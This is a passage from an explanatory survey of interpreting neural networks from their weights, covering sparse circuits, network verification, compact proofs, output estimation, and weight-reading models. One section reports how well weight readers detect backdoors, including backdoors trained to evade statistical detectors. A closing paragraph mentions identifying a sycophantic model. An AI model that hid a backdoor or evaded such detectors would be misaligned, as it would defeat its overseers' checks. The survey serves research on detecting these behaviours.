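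Drori concludes, rightly it seems, that the search is flawed and that his results are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits mostly held up, but only for circuits found by this kind of search, and nobody has shown that it holds for faithful ones. The account of how the model counts brackets is better supported because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Gao and colleagues also concede that freezing nodes at their averages is a weak test, and that their circuits did much worse when they replaced the unused nodes' values with others from real text. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which unused parts to remove, as VPD does.

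Methods that build a substitute for part of a dense model have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with known logic, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The substitute matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it.

### What is one weight for?

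Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search by studying one weight at a time in the full model, on ordinary text. They ask on which inputs the weight matters, and proceed as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. Show a language model the passages with the largest changes and ask for up to 100 short computer programs, each of which guesses from the nearby tokens whether the weight matters at a given place.
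3. Keep the weight only where a program says it matters, and measure how much of the damage this undoes.
4. Keep the weight only in all the other places, and check that this undoes little.

A program passes if the first version undoes at least 75% of the damage and the second undoes at most 25%. The program must also pick out no more than half of the tokens, since one that always answers "yes" would undo all the damage without explaining anything. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from". Keeping that weight only at those words undid all the damage, and keeping it everywhere else undid none.

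The researchers then tested the best program for each weight on new text. The stricter test uses ten new samples and requires a reliably good average.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has over six times as many interpretable weights by the stricter test. The other two models differ in too many ways, including the kind of text they handle, to attribute the gap between them to sparsity.

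Labels for single weights can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. But most weights still fail the test, even in the sparse models. The programs probably cause some of these failures because they look at nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas like "the subject of the sentence". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

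Drori's criticism doesn't apply here, because nobody prunes the model to make it perform a chosen task. But the programs describe only when a weight matters. To explain what the "import" weight does, someone would still have to find out what its neuron computes and where the result goes.

### Does any of this carry over to ordinary models?

Findings from models with bilinear layers may not need to carry over to other models, because these layers are efficient enough that a developer could use them in the model people run and then read that model's weights. Weight-sparse models are too inefficient for this, so what researchers learn from them is mainly useful if dense models work in a similar way.

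There are good reasons to doubt that sparse models learn the same algorithms as dense ones. Fixing the attention changed the algorithm for modular addition, and banning most connections is a much bigger change. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses, compared with 0.94 for two dense models, but models with different mechanisms can make similar errors.

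Making a dense model sparse after training doesn't seem to be enough to make its weights readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined DeiT-B, an ordinary vision transformer, after removing 70% or 90% of its weights. The circuits for recognising particular kinds of image contained 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than before, but on average they involved more of the model's nodes. This is only weak evidence about language models, because DeiT-B is a vision model and kept 10% or 30% of its weights, far more than one in 1,000. But it suggests that how a model is trained matters as well as how many of its weights are zero.

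Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The training rewarded the sparse model for successfully replacing parts of the dense one. They then found the coordinate in the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, worked less well.

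The edits suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the bridge can translate. They don't show that it computes this with the same connections as the sparse model, because editing an activation doesn't test how the dense model produced it. A stronger test would be to predict a dense model's mistakes from the sparse model's weights. Gao and colleagues have used a sparse model's weights to predict that same model's mistakes on long nested lists.

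## How much can be computed from the weights without running the network?

The weights determine the answer to every question about a network's outputs, but the answer may be too hard to compute. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. For neural networks, the difficulty depends a lot on whether the goal is a guarantee for every input, an average over many inputs, or a rough description.

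### Checking every input at once

Take the toy network again, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. If each input can be any number from 0 to 1, can the output ever exceed 1? Nobody can try all the inputs, because there are infinitely many. But each neuron is either on or off, and once we know which, the network is linear. Write s for x₁ + x₂:

| h₁ | h₂ | When this happens | Output | Largest output |
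|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | s = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | s from 0 to 1 | s | 1 |
| On | On | s from 1 to 2 | 2 − s | 1 |
| Off | On | Never | | |

So the output never exceeds 1. The same method works for any ReLU network and any question about linear limits on the inputs and outputs. For each on/off pattern of the neurons, linear programming can quickly determine whether any input breaks the limit. But n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

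A cleverer method might not need to go through them all, but there is probably no method that is always fast. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but a method that always finds one quickly would also lead to fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

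The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the kind called 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. One neuron can check a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

With inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, the result for a clause is 1 if at least one part of it holds and 0 if none does. If the network adds up the results for all the clauses, its output can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve these puzzles quickly.

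The proof by Katz and colleagues works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs could all be 0.5, every clause would count as true. They added a condition to rule out such values, but 0.5 satisfies it. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons is limited, so the difficulty comes from the neurons' on/off patterns.

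NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks, so it indicates little about how hard a typical trained network is to analyze. In the same work, Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Their program calculates the range of each neuron's pre-activation and splits a neuron into two cases, on and off, only if the range leaves its state undecided. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the ranges to settle the rest. The program proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, taking under eight hours in total and about 1,240 splits per network. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table it was meant to replace, and it ran out of time on some other properties.

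Larger sets of inputs generally take longer to check. For one encounter between aircraft, it took 6 seconds to prove that no input change of up to 0.01 alters the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Some evidence also suggests that most patterns never occur. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that the average number of patterns in a network with random weights is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however deep the network is. The paper also found similar numbers during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the limit is about 2.4 trillion, far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. But the layers of a language model have hundreds of input dimensions, so the limit for them is itself enormous.

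### Proofs that use the mechanism

If someone understands how a network works, they may be able to prove things about it with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The models had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

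The QK and OV products show how the head finds the largest of four numbers. Its attention score for a number rises by about 1.24 for each step in size, so a 21 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 20. The head then copies what it attends to. The copying fails for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives a number, plus an argument that the model's true accuracy is at least that number. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of how the model works.

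A much shorter proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. For the input 3, 40, 12, 25, the model should answer 40, and it gives its answer at the last position, which holds 25. If the model is right when both of the other numbers are 3, and right when both are 12, then it is also right when one is 3 and the other is 12. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst possible order for them, but order has little effect on these models' output.

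A third kind of proof also uses the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. If the largest number is 40, the head attends little to much smaller numbers, so the proof can treat them all as one case and assume they have the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
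| Also group the much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses another 25 points, though it is only 16 times shorter than the second.

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to use the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to the score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. The proof in the last row of the table has this problem. In the row above, Gross and colleagues avoid much of it by moving the part of one term that depends only on y into the other term before finding the worst case.

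The proofs also give a way to grade an explanation. The claim that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to implies that the table of attention scores has rank one. This is nearly true, since the table's largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. Among proofs of the same kind that rely on this claim, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models in which the claim was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs for testing explanations, whatever method produced them. This test is stricter than checking whether a circuit gives the right answers when the rest of the model is set to its average, because a proof allows for the worst values the unexplained parts could take.

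That strictness is also the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem should get worse in models with more layers than the one-layer models they studied. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, where they still had to multiply the matrices out in full.

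### Estimating an average without samples

One way round this obstacle is to assume that small errors don't systematically add up, and to accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for a network's average output in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of the network has n neurons and random weights, and the inputs are Gaussian. The usual method is to average the network's outputs over many random inputs, but halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs.

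Wu and colleagues never run the network on an input. In its simplest form, their method works like this:

1. Start with the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs, μ and Σ.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace them with Wμ and WΣWᵀ, which is exact.
3. At each nonlinearity, calculate the means and covariances of the neurons' outputs from those of their pre-activations.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report its mean.

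The third step extends the slope formula for a single ReLU. If two neurons have Gaussian pre-activations with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

a₁a₂c + ½b₁b₂c² + …

where a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities that each neuron is on, and b₁ and b₂ are the heights of their bell curves at zero. Suppose both pre-activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and c is 0.1. The first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0008, and their sum is correct to four decimal places. In a wide random network, different neurons are only weakly correlated, so a few terms are enough.

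But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so c is 1 when the formula gives its variance. The first two terms then add up to 0.33, while the true variance is 0.34. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues calculate such terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer improved the estimates.

The formula also assumes Gaussian pre-activations, which is only approximately true after the first nonlinearity. More accurate versions therefore carry further statistics, called cumulants, from layer to layer. The first two orders are the means and covariances. The higher orders are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

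For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, but they ran their main experiments on ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

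The method is especially useful for rare events. An event that happens once in 500,000 inputs will probably never appear in a sample of 5,695, so sampling reveals almost nothing about how often it happens. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%. The method would be very useful to a developer who wants to know how often a network does something dangerous, if it worked on the networks people deploy.

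So far there is no evidence that the method works on trained networks. It relies on the weights being random, so that small correlations between neurons mostly cancel. Training selects weights that produce particular outputs, which may well make those correlations add up. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, and think this may require a record of the training process. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because its weights were no longer random.

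The other difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that a language model receives, as there is for Gaussian inputs or positions in a board game. For images of digits, Belrose and Rigg measured the means and covariances, which makes the method depend on data again. Even a perfect estimate of an average would also reveal very little about the mechanism that produces it.

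### Training a network to read other networks

Another approach is to train a second network to translate weights into descriptions. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tried this with 60,000 image classifiers. He started each one from the same trained network, reset about 400,000 of its weights, and retrained it to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. The second network, a transformer with 400 million parameters, received the retrained weights and had to name the object.

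At first, the right object was among the reader's top ten guesses 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The reader had overfitted, partly because reordering a classifier's neurons changes its weights but not the function it computes. Atkinson added reordered copies of the classifiers to the training data, up to 400 for each original. This raised top-ten accuracy to 86.2%, and the reader's first guess was right 71.3% of the time.

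The reader did much worse on classifiers that recognise two kinds of object: both kinds were among its top ten guesses only 8.1% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled neurons without moving their outgoing weights to match, which destroys a classifier's function but keeps many of the statistics of its weights. The reader still identified the original object far more often than chance, though less often as he shuffled more layers. So it relied partly on patterns in the weights that correlate with a classifier's function but don't produce it.

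Others build the symmetry into the reader instead of adding copies. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) describe a reader that accepts networks of different designs and whose answer can't depend on the order of the neurons. It was better than the earlier methods they compared it with at ranking transformers of unfamiliar designs by performance. But explaining how a network works is much harder than predicting how well it performs.

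Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, set a harder task. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to calculate the output of a tiny transformer, with about 2,000 parameters, from its weights and a given input. When the model had to calculate a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%. Ignoring the MLP weights altogether gives 45.1%, because the residual connection passes the block's input straight through. Accuracy reached 99% only when the model did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest. This shows that a language model can learn to multiply by weights it has never seen, although ordinary code can already do the same multiplication.

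Kabra and colleagues then trained a model to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as whether any neurons never switch on. They used it to look for backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a particular token appears, although its training included no networks with backdoors. Each score below is the chance that the method rates a random network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The statistic combines measurements of the attention weights.

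| Backdoor | Trained reader | Handmade statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Much fainter | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Mostly bypasses attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The reader's advantage is that it works moderately well on every type. But in a separate test on standard backdoors, catching 94% of them meant also flagging 20% of the clean networks. Starting from the model that had learned to calculate outputs made detection worse overall, which suggests that the reader mostly detects unusual statistics rather than working out what the network computes. Even a far better reader couldn't be guaranteed to find everything, since it is theoretically possible to hide a property in a network from anyone who inspects its weights.

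### Giving the weights to a general-purpose model

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5, without special training, received the weights of image classifiers as text and had to say what each classifier did. Each classifier had about 125,000 numbers, and the model had no calculator and couldn't run code.

It was good at local arithmetic. It calculated from the statistics stored in one network's normalisation layers that training had stopped after about three steps. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, it found that the output weights fell into two groups, one for vehicles and one for animals.

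The model was much worse at identifying what the groups meant. When the researcher reordered the outputs of one classifier, the model still found the two groups, but it named their members in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also misidentified a classifier trained on food photographs as a CIFAR-10 classifier. For another classifier, which identified types of land in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, the model was 70% confident that the training data were pictures of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". When the researcher scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

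Most of these results come from single runs, and 125,000 weights may be too many for any reader to follow by hand, so these results are weak evidence about what such models could do with better tools. But they show that a correct guess about a famous dataset is poor evidence that a model has followed the computation in the weights.

The study responded to a report by Takehi and colleagues earlier in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights directly. For example, the model named the game a small network had learned to play, and raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. In the game experiment, however, the prompt explained what each input stood for. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that the edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation, so the improvement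 may have come more from trial and error than from reading the weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this ability, found that language models could write working control networks from scratch but were not yet precise enough to repair faults without causing damage elsewhere.

In one of the report's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. It couldn't identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone, but it could when it was also given the models' attention patterns.
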